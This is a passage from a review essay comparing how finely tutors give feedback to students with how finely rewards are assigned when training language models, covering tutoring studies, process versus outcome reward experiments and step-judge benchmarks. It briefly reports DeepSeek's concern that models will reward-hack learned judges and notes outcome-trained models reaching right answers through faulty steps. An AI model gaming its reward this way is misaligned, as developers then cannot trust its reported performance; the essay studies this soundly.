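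VanLehn reports four studies comparing the dialogue with the text. Students did better with the dialogue in the first, but its content did not properly match the text's. The second and fourth studies, with 26 and 12 students, found no reliable difference. In the third, with 21 students, those who used the text did better by 0.34 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Studies this small can't exclude a modest effect in either direction, but they provide no evidence that the dialogue helped once the content was the same.

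LearnLab describes a similar pattern that Martha Evens and Joel Michael found in physiology. Medical students predicted what happens when an artificial pacemaker malfunctions. They filled in a table with a plus, a minus or a zero to show whether quantities such as heart rate would rise, fall or stay the same in each period, and every entry counted as a step. A program called CIRCSIM showed a short passage of text for each wrong entry. Its successor, CIRCSIM-Tutor, replaced the passage with a typed dialogue about the entry and the concepts behind it. Students who used either program or worked with expert human tutors made similar gains, and all of them gained more than students who only read a text. Some of these groups took part years apart, between 1993 and 2002, so the direct comparison of the two programs deserves more weight than the overall ranking.

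An experiment with NORMIT gives some evidence against the plateau. NORMIT teaches data normalization, which means organizing database tables so that they don't store the same fact repeatedly. *The effect of interaction granularity on learning with a data normalization tutor* (Weerasinghe, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2013) compared the standard version, which responded to errors with hints, with a version that held dialogues adapted to the student. Students learned more from the dialogues, and the researchers concluded that finer interaction was better in this setting. An adaptive dialogue can differ from a hint in content as well as in grain, so the result counts against the plateau only to the extent that both groups received the same content. It is still a reason to treat the plateau as a tendency that may have exceptions.

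### The missing comparison with answers

None of the experiments above includes an answer-based tutor, so they provide little evidence about the gain from answer-based to step-based tutoring. A 1999 experiment by the physicists Frederick Reif and Lisa Scott comes closer to testing it. They divided 45 students from one physics class into three equal groups, which did their homework in different ways. One group worked in a six-person room where two tutors helped whoever needed it. The second used a computer program that gave immediate feedback and hints on each step, and sometimes asked the student to find the wrong steps in a finished solution. The third did homework as usual, with help available from a textbook, friends and teaching assistants.

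According to LearnLab, students with human tutors beat the usual homework by 1.31 standard deviations, and those with the program beat it by 1.01. The difference between the human tutors and the program was not reliable. But both taught a problem-solving method that the textbook and lectures may not have mentioned, so the homework group could have done worse because nobody had taught them the method. This confound undermines the apparent gain over homework, though it does not affect the comparison between the program and the human tutors. Usual homework is also a poor stand-in for answer-based tutoring, since it comes without immediate feedback.

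LearnLab also cites an experiment in which students solved problems while watching a video of another student being tutored. Pairs who watched the video learned as much as students with a human tutor, and more than pairs or individuals who had only a textbook. LearnLab classifies the video as step-based instruction because pairs could compare each step they took with the one in the video. It acknowledges that such classifications may seem forced, since none of the four groups of studies it reviews was designed to test the plateau.

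Hausmann and colleagues tested for a plateau in the experiment described earlier, which compared answer-only Andes, full Andes and human tutors. They knew of no previous study that had compared all three. Students using full Andes did worst on the multiple-choice questions, so those results looked like what the researchers called an "interaction valley" rather than a plateau. The difference between full Andes and human tutors was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

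The experimenters noticed that students with full Andes had attempted fewer of the four training problems, and suspected that the full program took longer to learn. The experiment had only 21 students, and the experimenters had not yet analysed the quantitative problems, so this is weak evidence about learning. But it does illustrate a drawback of finer feedback, which is that when time is limited, students who have to enter and correct every step get through fewer problems than students who only enter answers.

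### Why gains might level off

VanLehn's main explanation is that instructors place steps close enough together that most students can eventually work out each step from the one before. Most students can then correct a wrong step alone or with a hint, but many can't get from the problem to the answer in a single step.

Motivation may also play a part. VanLehn thinks a student who has just failed at a step wants to know why, and will pay as much attention to a paragraph of text as to a dialogue. He concludes that the content of the help matters rather than its form.

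This explanation makes the plateau less surprising and less general. If designers define a step as a gap that students can bridge, finer feedback should add little by definition. If each step required ten difficult inferences, finer feedback would probably help a great deal. The lesson for supervision is that finer feedback stops helping once the learner can reliably find and repair the mistakes within a unit of work. That unit need not be one line, because its size depends on the learner and the task.

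LearnLab adds that the plateau applies only to complex tasks with several steps, and only when all students learn the same content from the same tasks. The second condition limits the finding's practical use, because a real tutor's main advantage may be the freedom to change the content. The fourth Why2 experiment shows how much that freedom might help students who lack the background for a text.

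Another possibility is that tutors could gain more from a fine grain but rarely take the chance. VanLehn's survey of human tutoring gives this some support. Tutors seldom ask questions that would reveal a specific misconception. Students seldom ask much either. In one study, medical students asked about three substantive questions per hour. Tutors who worked with the same student for a long time, and so could learn that student's weaknesses, were no more effective than tutors who rotated. If typical tutors don't use what they could find out, the plateau reflects typical tutoring, not the limit of what fine feedback can achieve.

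Experiments with Cordillera, a physics tutor that converses with students, suggest that such tutors could teach better. At many points in a problem, Cordillera can either ask the student for the next step or state it. Its developers first let it choose at random and recorded how much students learned. They then used reinforcement learning on those records to find better rules for choosing. VanLehn reports that 29 students who worked with the improved rules gained 0.84 standard deviations more than 64 students who had the random choices. That is five times the average difference between substep-based and step-based tutoring, and it came from better decisions within the same program. However, the comparison was with random decisions, which a competent tutor would presumably improve on.

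In another experiment, Cordillera asked conceptual questions between steps, such as whether you can tell the direction of a rock's velocity from its kinetic energy. Its students did better on conceptual problems than students who used Andes and reflected on the concepts afterwards (d = 0.50), but no better on quantitative ones. VanLehn thinks they probably paid more attention to the concepts when they came up mid-problem. Discussing concepts during a problem may therefore teach things that a test of quantitative problem solving would miss.

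### Later reviews

Later evidence also suggests that feedback finer than individual steps adds little, but it points to smaller benefits from tutoring systems in ordinary schools. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, the 2016 review by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher, found average effects of 0.60 for step-based systems and 0.63 for substep-based ones, according to Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* These averages are nearly equal, whereas VanLehn's corresponding averages were 0.76 and 0.40. Kulik and Fletcher compared tutoring systems with normal classroom teaching, while VanLehn's "no tutoring" groups mostly read texts and solved problems without feedback. Both reviews took these averages from separate experiments, so neither pair of figures isolates the effect of finer feedback.

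In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the average effect was 0.73 on locally developed tests but only 0.13 on standardized ones. A locally developed test can closely match what the system teaches, so it is sensitive to learning that material but a poor guide to broader improvement. The Why2 team also wrote its own tests, based on the principles and misconceptions in its lessons. Those tests are fair for comparing groups that studied the same content, but they would not show whether dialogue helped students with anything else.

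Leite and colleagues combined 77 effects from 18 studies of 11 tutoring systems in US schools, all of which met a federal standard for research design. They found an average effect of 0.27, using a measure very similar to d, compared with 0.76 for step-based tutoring in VanLehn's review. Differences in students, tests and comparison groups could account for much of the gap. Duration may also matter. An earlier review of mathematics tutoring in schools, which Leite and colleagues cite, found an average effect of 0.52 in short studies, 0.06 in those lasting a semester and −0.02 in those lasting a year or more. Students in the Why2 experiments trained for a few hours, so the experiments could not show whether a difference between grain sizes would grow or fade over a school year.

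Leite and colleagues looked at particular kinds of support instead of comparing grains. Worked examples, which show students a full solution step by step, were among the best predictors of how well a system did. Their search covered work published from 2011 to 2021, before tutors built on large language models became common. Recent trials of those tutors mostly compare students who have access to one with students who don't, which tests whether the tutor helps but not which grain works best. These tutors would suit an experiment comparing grains, because the same model could respond to answers, steps or single inferences while drawing on the same explanations, and experimenters could recruit the hundreds of students per group that the earlier studies lacked.

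## What AI experiments found as rewards became finer

Comparing coarse and fine feedback should be easier with AI models than with students. Copies of a model all start with the same knowledge, and developers can train each copy on the same problems with a different kind of reward, then test it on a thousand questions. But many AI experiments have the same weakness as the tutoring ones, because researchers who make rewards finer often change something else too, such as who judges the work or how much computation the training uses.

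### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For the outcome-based version, the model started with five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. Imitating these solutions is more like studying worked examples than getting a score for each step, so the two versions differ in more than how fine the feedback was.

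They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

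On the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while their process reward model learned from human judgements of the steps.

| Training | Method of selection | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
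| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but with more faulty reasoning behind them. It also needed much less human input, only a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. The trace error rates are imprecise because the human raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates fall to 7.9% for the model trained on final answers and 4.8% for the model trained on human solutions. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%.

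The two kinds of reward model chose about equally well. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions matched human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

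Uesato and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies, starting from the model that had imitated human solutions. One policy learned from whole solutions that the outcome reward model rated highly, and another from solutions built step by step, with the process reward model picking the best of 96 candidates for each step. When each policy wrote a single solution, with no reward model choosing among several, the error rate was 31.2% for the first and 34.4% for the second. Training on right answers alone gave 35.0%. Step judgements therefore made little difference to the policy's answers, although the process reward model had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

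OpenAI's researchers collected many more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used about 800,000 human judgements of steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They tested only how well reward models choose among solutions. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. They report that the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

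These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with better controls. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. One group learned which steps were sound, up to the first error. A second learned only whether every step was sound, and a third learned whether the final answer was right. The first group was best at choosing solutions at every amount of data. Its labels came from the same judge as the second group's and differed only in that they also marked where the first error was, so that extra information was enough to improve the models' choices.

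Process supervision helped much more here than in DeepMind's experiment. Lightman and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of supervision, since their smaller experiment also suggested that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They also used harder problems and a more capable model. Difficulty within MATH does not seem to matter much, because the process reward model led at every level. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, since a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores too highly.

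The OpenAI result is strong evidence that step labels make better judges, but it doesn't show that those judges would make better teachers.

### DeepSeek's decision against process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, a reasoning model, but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three problems. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, DeepSeek's researchers considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model judges the steps, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the process. They still found process reward models good at re-ranking finished solutions, which agrees with OpenAI's result.

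For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a required output format, using rules to check both. R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, learned this way from about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Outcome rewards can therefore train a capable reasoning model when answers are easy to check.

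The paper gives no accuracy figures for training with process rewards, so readers can't tell how much worse they were, or whether they were worse at all before accounting for the extra computation. DeepSeek also avoided using learned models to judge the *outcomes* of reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. Its decision against process rewards therefore had at least as much to do with unreliable judges as with how fine the rewards were. A program that could check each step as reliably as a final answer would avoid two of the three problems.

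Model size may matter as well. DeepSeek first tried this kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later did improve, however. A weak model rarely reaches the right answer to a hard problem, so outcome rewards give it little to learn from.

### Step rewards for a very small model

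If weak models need more guidance, finer rewards should help them most. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for overly long solutions. They trained the model with GRPO, using process rewards, outcome rewards and three mixtures of the two.

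| Weight on process reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |

The ten-point gap between process and outcome rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of 1,319 test questions, though luck in training could account for some of it. The process reward also contained more information. It was based on comparing the model's work with a reference solution. The last calculation in that solution usually produces the answer, so "process only" training still rewarded right answers to some extent.

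The mixture with one tenth process weight did worse than outcome rewards alone, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. The GRPO formula suggests how such a conflict could arise. When all five attempts at a problem fail, their outcome rewards are all zero, so any differences in total reward come from the process reward. The formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the 0.1 weight and gives the process reward its full effect. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the outcome reward dominates. The policy would therefore learn mainly from steps on some problems and mainly from answers on others. This could explain the worse result, but so could an unlucky training run.

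The paper's abstract also claims that process rewards produced sounder reasoning, with more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference solutions, but its table shows the reverse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's. The process-trained model's solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6. Even the share of steps that earned a process reward was lower, at 64% compared with 77%.

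With 45 questions, the difference in validity is 10 valid solutions against 18, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The mixture with nine tenths process weight had the highest validity, at 60%, so a small outcome reward may have helped keep the reasoning valid. This experiment does not support the claim that step rewards made the reasoning sounder. Its results are almost the opposite of DeepMind's, where process-based training improved the reasoning much more than the answers.

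### Credit for tokens, segments and whole solutions

VinePPO gives each line of a solution its own credit by sampling new continuations to find out which steps helped. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to segments of any length, which let the researchers vary how finely they assigned credit while still basing all of it on checks of final answers.

They measured segments in "cutpoints", tokens to which the policy had given a probability below 0.9, where the solution might easily have gone another way. In one wrong solution, a cutpoint fell on the first digit of 600, where the model should have written 24. Segments with an equal number of cutpoints worked better than segments of equal length, presumably because little changes during a stretch of near-certain text.

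In their main test of how finely to assign rewards, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with segments of 2, 5 or 100 cutpoints. Accuracy was much lower with 100 cutpoints than with 5, and only slightly higher with 2. They treat 100 as close to scoring the whole solution once and 2 as close to scoring every token, though they tested neither extreme. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method matched VinePPO's accuracy with far fewer segments. Both results resemble the interaction plateau.

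Another of their experiments complicates the picture. Besides changing the grain, their method updates the policy only at the cutpoints and ignores the near-certain tokens in between. They tested this restriction separately, on the same school problems:

| Credit | Update every token | Update only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segments of 5 cutpoints | 55.0% | 56.7% |

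Segment credit adds 9.3 points when the training updates every token, but only 3.1 when it updates just the uncertain ones. Restricting the updates requires no information about which parts of a solution were good, yet it provides most of the benefit that one might otherwise attribute to finer feedback. Comparing only standard GRPO with the full method would therefore overstate the benefit of segment credit.

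The benefit also depends on how long the model's solutions may be. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of their method for long solutions. On MATH problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it scored 73.6%, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. At 4,000 tokens the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%, and at 32,000 they were 84.8% and 84.0%. Segment credit apparently did more to shorten the model's solutions than to help it solve new problems. Shorter solutions save computation, but a test with a tight token limit would make this improvement look like a large gain in ability.

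### Agents that work in turns

An agent's work divides into steps more naturally than a mathematical solution does, because the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and each turn can change something that a program can check. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this to vary how finely rewards were given while keeping the information almost the same, which makes it one of the cleanest comparisons available.

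They trained agents on AppWorld, a collection of tasks that involve several apps. One of their examples asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. A set of programmed checks decides whether the final state is right. Ma and colleagues ran the same checks after every turn and rewarded the turn for any change in the share that passed:

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

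Here Φ is the share of checks that pass after a turn, and c is a constant set to 0.5. If the alarm task has three checks, moving the wake-up alarm earns 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing, and undoing earlier progress reduces the agent's reward. With outcome rewards alone, an agent that completes two of the three changes gets the same zero as one that completes none.

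To separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of its placement, they also trained agents that received one score for the whole attempt, with total progress included in it. The table shows the share of tasks completed by three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, averaged over three training runs.

| Credit | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
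| Progress credited to the whole attempt | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress credited to each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Measuring how much of a task the agent had finished helped little unless the training also accounted for *when* it finished each part. Going finer than turns did not help. Spreading the progress rewards over individual tokens gave results 8.3 points lower than turn-level credit for the smallest model and 3.6 points lower for the middle one, with no real difference for the largest. A turn is a natural limit here because the checks can detect a change only after the agent has acted.

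The advantage of turn-level over whole-attempt credit shrank from 6.1 points to 2.2 as the models got larger. On a harder test, which included apps the agents had not seen in training, the advantage fell from 5.1 points to 1.7, then rose to 3.1 for the largest model. At that size, an outcome-only method called RLOO came within 0.2 points of turn-level credit on the first test.

Other details of the training sometimes mattered more than how fine the rewards were. Another method in the comparison, GiGPO, used the same progress rewards but discounted later rewards when crediting earlier turns. At the largest size it completed only 57.0% of tasks, far below plain GRPO, and Ma and colleagues trace this to the discounting. *AttnSR* (2026) found that the way credit is distributed across steps also matters, in an experiment with ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands.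 Giving later steps more credit by a fixed formula raised success by 1.1 points over PPO, while allocating credit according to the model's attention (its internal weighting of earlier text) raised it by 5.8. The two versions differed in other ways too, so the use of attention may not explain the whole gap.

In another ALFWorld experiment, combining credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step worked better than using either alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested five fixed mixtures of the two on a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. With no step credit, the agent succeeded 85.9% of the time. As the weight on steps increased, success rose to 91.2% and 93.1%, then fell to 92.4%, and to 84.6% with step credit alone. Because the experiment varied the mixture and not the size of the unit, it suggests that the two kinds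 of credit complement each other, but not that a unit halfway between a step and an attempt would be best.

*SeekJudge* (2026) likewise found that adding a step score to a score for the whole attempt helped. A 7-billion-parameter agent that operates presentation software improved from 33.6% to 38.8% on its test tasks.

The best unit for assigning rewards can also change during a single training run. In *CM2* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each turn of a conversation, and an agent that uses software tools earned rewards for meeting the criteria. At first, the agent learned fastest with credit for each step, more slowly with credit for each turn, and slowest with credit for the whole attempt. But training with finer credit collapsed earlier and more severely, while training with whole-attempt credit remained stable and kept improving. The researchers attribute this to noise, and recommend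 using detailed criteria to judge the work but coarse units to assign the reward.

### A plateau, a peak or neither

Two further experiments with mathematical reasoning found that a middle grain worked best. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) varied the size of the segments that received credit and found that a middle size gave the best accuracy for a given amount of training time. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained models to write shorter solutions by penalizing chunks that contributed little. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 83.6% with chunks of 150 tokens and 86.5% with chunks of 350. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 34.0% with chunks of 350 to 29.0% with chunks of 650. These differences are small, and because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, five percentage points is one and a half problems.

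| Experiment | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, school mathematics | Much worse | 5 cutpoints | Slightly better |
| Ma and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 6.1 points worse | One turn | 8.3 points worse |
| Ma and colleagues, 35 billion parameters | 2.2 points worse | One turn | About the same |
| *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | 5.0 points worse (AIME) | 350 tokens | 2.9 points worse (MATH) |

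The first and third rows look like plateaus, and the other two look like peaks. There is no strong reason to expect the same shape in every experiment, because whether finer credit becomes useless or harmful depends on how noisy it is, how many resources the extra estimates take, and whether the verifier can judge the unit being credited.

The papers do agree that giving finer credit than one score per attempt usually helps, and that most of the gain comes well before the finest grain. Even this needs some caution, because most of these papers introduce a new method and vary the grain partly to justify a default setting, and researchers are more likely to publish a method when their preferred setting performs best. The models are also small by current standards.

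The results differ more on whether step rewards can replace outcome rewards. In *GRPO-VPS*, accuracy was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with outcome rewards alone and 50.1% with segment rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues found that process rewards alone did best, ahead of every mixture. The content of the rewards probably explains much of the difference. Palandye's process reward compared the model's work with a correct solution, while *GRPO-VPS* reports that its segment rewards lack a reliable link to the overall result. Signals called "process rewards" can carry very different amounts of information, so the label alone doesn't predict how well training will go.

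### Why the tutoring and AI curves cannot be overlaid

The interaction plateau and the AI results can't be plotted on the same vertical axis, because tutoring researchers report effect sizes while AI researchers usually report percentage points on a benchmark. Converting one into the other gives absurd results. For the smallest model in *ProCredit*, turn-level credit beat GRPO by 5.2 points, and the standard deviation across training runs was about 1 point. Dividing the first number by the second gives an "effect size" of about 5.4, seven times VanLehn's average for step-based tutoring. This doesn't show that the model gained more than the students did, because training runs of the same model naturally vary little, whereas students differ in background, ability and motivation.

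The horizontal axes don't match either. VanLehn counts inferences, while AI researchers count tokens, cutpoints, lines or turns. In one turn, an agent may read a list, decide what to change and write the code to do it, which could easily require more inferences than a whole step in a physics problem. A token is usually far smaller than an inference, and no tutor responds to anything so small, so the finest AI conditions have no counterpart in tutoring.

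A student also gets more from feedback than a policy gets from a reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that give models feedback in words, arranges training methods by how much of a critique they keep. At one end, the model learns from the full text of the critique, and at the other, training reduces the judgement to a single number. When a tutor gives feedback on smaller steps, the student often gets more instruction too, whereas a policy whose work is scored in smaller units gets only more numbers.

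Practice makes up for some of this, because misplaced credit can cancel out over millions of attempts like R1-Zero's but not over a student's handful of problems. A policy with plenty of attempts may therefore stop benefiting from extra detail at a coarser grain than a student would, even if finer feedback would help both at first.

Finer rewards also take more computation. Suppose a solution has 30 cutpoints and the developer samples nine continuations after each segment. Segments of five cutpoints require 54 continuations, while segments of two require 135. The finer version therefore uses much more computation on the same number of problems, or trains on fewer problems in the same computing time. Tutoring experimenters face a similar choice, since finer feedback usually takes students longer. A curve can rise, flatten or fall depending on whether the experimenter fixes the number of problems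 or the total time, and the published experiments do not all fix the same one.

Comparing how the benefit changes *within* each setting is safer. Human tutors helped novices far more than students who already knew some physics, at least when the material was hard. On familiar apps, turn-level credit helped the smallest of Ma's models most and the largest least. Both findings fit the idea that learners need finer feedback when they can't find or fix their own mistakes, though the AI finding is tentative because results on unfamiliar apps were less regular.

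## What a supervisor can see and judge in a step

DeepSeek gave up on process reward models partly because it couldn't get reliable judgements of individual steps. Any supervisor giving finer feedback has the same problem, since a wrong judgement about a step can be worse than none. Human tutors are a useful place to start because researchers have measured what tutors notice and miss in a student's work.

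### What human tutors notice

Human tutors respond to nearly every mistake. In one study that VanLehn reviews, 95% of the errors that students didn't immediately catch themselves led to remedial dialogue. In another, every error did. The response is often indirect, and a third study found that tutors openly acknowledged only 24% of errors.

Tutors are much worse at working out why a student made a mistake. They usually know which pieces of correct knowledge the student still lacks, but rarely know what false belief the student holds. They do make rough distinctions between kinds of error. One study found that tutors simply corrected obvious slips, such as typos, and used more indirect prompts when an error looked like a misunderstanding.

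When researchers gave tutors detailed information about a student's misconceptions, the tutors typically taught the same way as before and got no better results. Information about which correct knowledge the student lacked did make tutors more effective. This may be because knowing the misconception doesn't change what a tutor teaches. In the Porsche problem, a tutor who knows that a student thinks the car travels at its final speed throughout would probably explain average velocity, as would a tutor who knows only that she hasn't mastered it. VanLehn reports that when students make errors, tutors simply teach the correct knowledge again, and that this seems to be enough for most students.

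These findings describe what tutors usually do, but tutors can do more. In some early studies, tutors followed a script of questions about the causes of heavy rainfall, and uncovered and removed students' misconceptions.

Spotting a bad step is therefore a separate skill from knowing its cause, and a supervisor can achieve a lot with only the first. Process rewards can be useful, for example, even though they mark where the policy went wrong and not why. The cause matters more when a developer wants to predict the policy's other mistakes. A faulty average velocity could be a one-off slip or the result of a rule that the policy applies to every accelerating object, and the bad step looks the same in both cases.

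### Where step labels come from

Developers can get the step labels for a process reward model from people, from sampled continuations or from another model.

Labels from people are the most direct, but they take a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's 800,000 judgements covered competition-style problems, and harder problems need annotators with more expertise. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by language models. Even these experts hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. By a rough count, producing the final set of 3,400 solutions took about 19,000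 expert judgements.

Experts disagree most on hard problems. Among the solutions the team kept, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 48% of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also point out that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models write longer reasoning, and that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty.

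Labeling a step by sampling continuations from it uses computation instead of expert time, but it shows only whether the model can still reach the right answer. The label can be wrong if the model is too weak to finish from a sound step or if it recovers from a false one.

Right answers from flawed work are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH dataset and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Uesato's team had suggested that bad steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics. That seems true of school arithmetic but not of Olympiad problems, so both outcome rewards and labels from continuations become less trustworthy as problems get harder.

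The remaining option is to have a stronger model judge each step, which needs neither experts nor repeated attempts. The new judge may inherit the stronger model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn of correlated errors when feedback rests on little independent evidence. For example, if the policy and its judge both misunderstand a theorem, the judge will approve steps that misuse it.

### What ProcessBench measures

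The labelled solutions from Zheng and colleagues make up ProcessBench, a widely used test of step judges. The judge reads a problem and a solution, then either identifies the first faulty step or finds no errors. Steps after the first error don't count because it is unclear how to mark them. For example, if a solution wrongly finds that x is 2 instead of 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give false results.

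The team also had to decide what counted as a step. Some models split their solutions into fragments too short to be complete thoughts, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. So before annotation, the team had a language model divide every solution again into logically complete steps.

The score, F1, combines a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

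$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

On the Omni-MATH problems, Llama-3.3-70B approved 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. Llama's F1 was 43.0, well below the simple average of 59.

| Judge | Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd labels | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
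| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with OpenAI's labels | People | 56.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | A stronger model | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | None, only instructions | 84.6 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | None, only outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, only instructions | 87.9 |

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report GPT-5's score in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. They also trained a 20-billion-parameter judge that scored 84.4. The other scores in the table come from Fan and colleagues. The old OpenAI model o1-mini also leads the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026), but neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026.

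The first two judges in the table are models of the same family and size, so the gap between their scores suggests that human labels are better than labels from continuations, although the training data also differed in other ways. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a judge trained on "pseudo labels" in place of human ones. The other judges differ too much in size and training for us to rank the sources of their labels. General reasoning models do very well without special training as judges, and *PRIME* (2026) similarly found that they could already tell valid reasoning from lucky guesses.

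Judges also do better when they can see what came after a step. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of the cases they analysed when it couldn't see later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. The improvement came largely from detours, where a model tries something that looks wrong and later makes good use of it. Immediate feedback can therefore be less accurate. Andes has to judge each equation without seeing what follows, whereas a developer who scores finished rollouts can use the later steps.

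Mistakes in an agent's work are harder to locate than mistakes in mathematics. On a test of household tasks, online shopping and general assistance, GPT-4.1 found the earliest error 28% of the time when asked directly, and the best judge from Zhang and colleagues found it 54% of the time.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can do well on ProcessBench by identifying the faulty step without understanding what is wrong with it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Each judge had to decide whether a proof was valid and explain its decision, and another model compared the explanation with an expert's analysis.

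GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if its explanation also agreed with the expert's. About a quarter of the model's correct rejections were therefore at least partly lucky. The best judge overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an F1 of 65.1 under the stricter standard.

The judges also applied very different standards. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a serious error. If a developer used either model to label steps, the new judge would learn that model's standard, which is too lenient for Claude Opus 4.8 and too strict for GPT-5.5.

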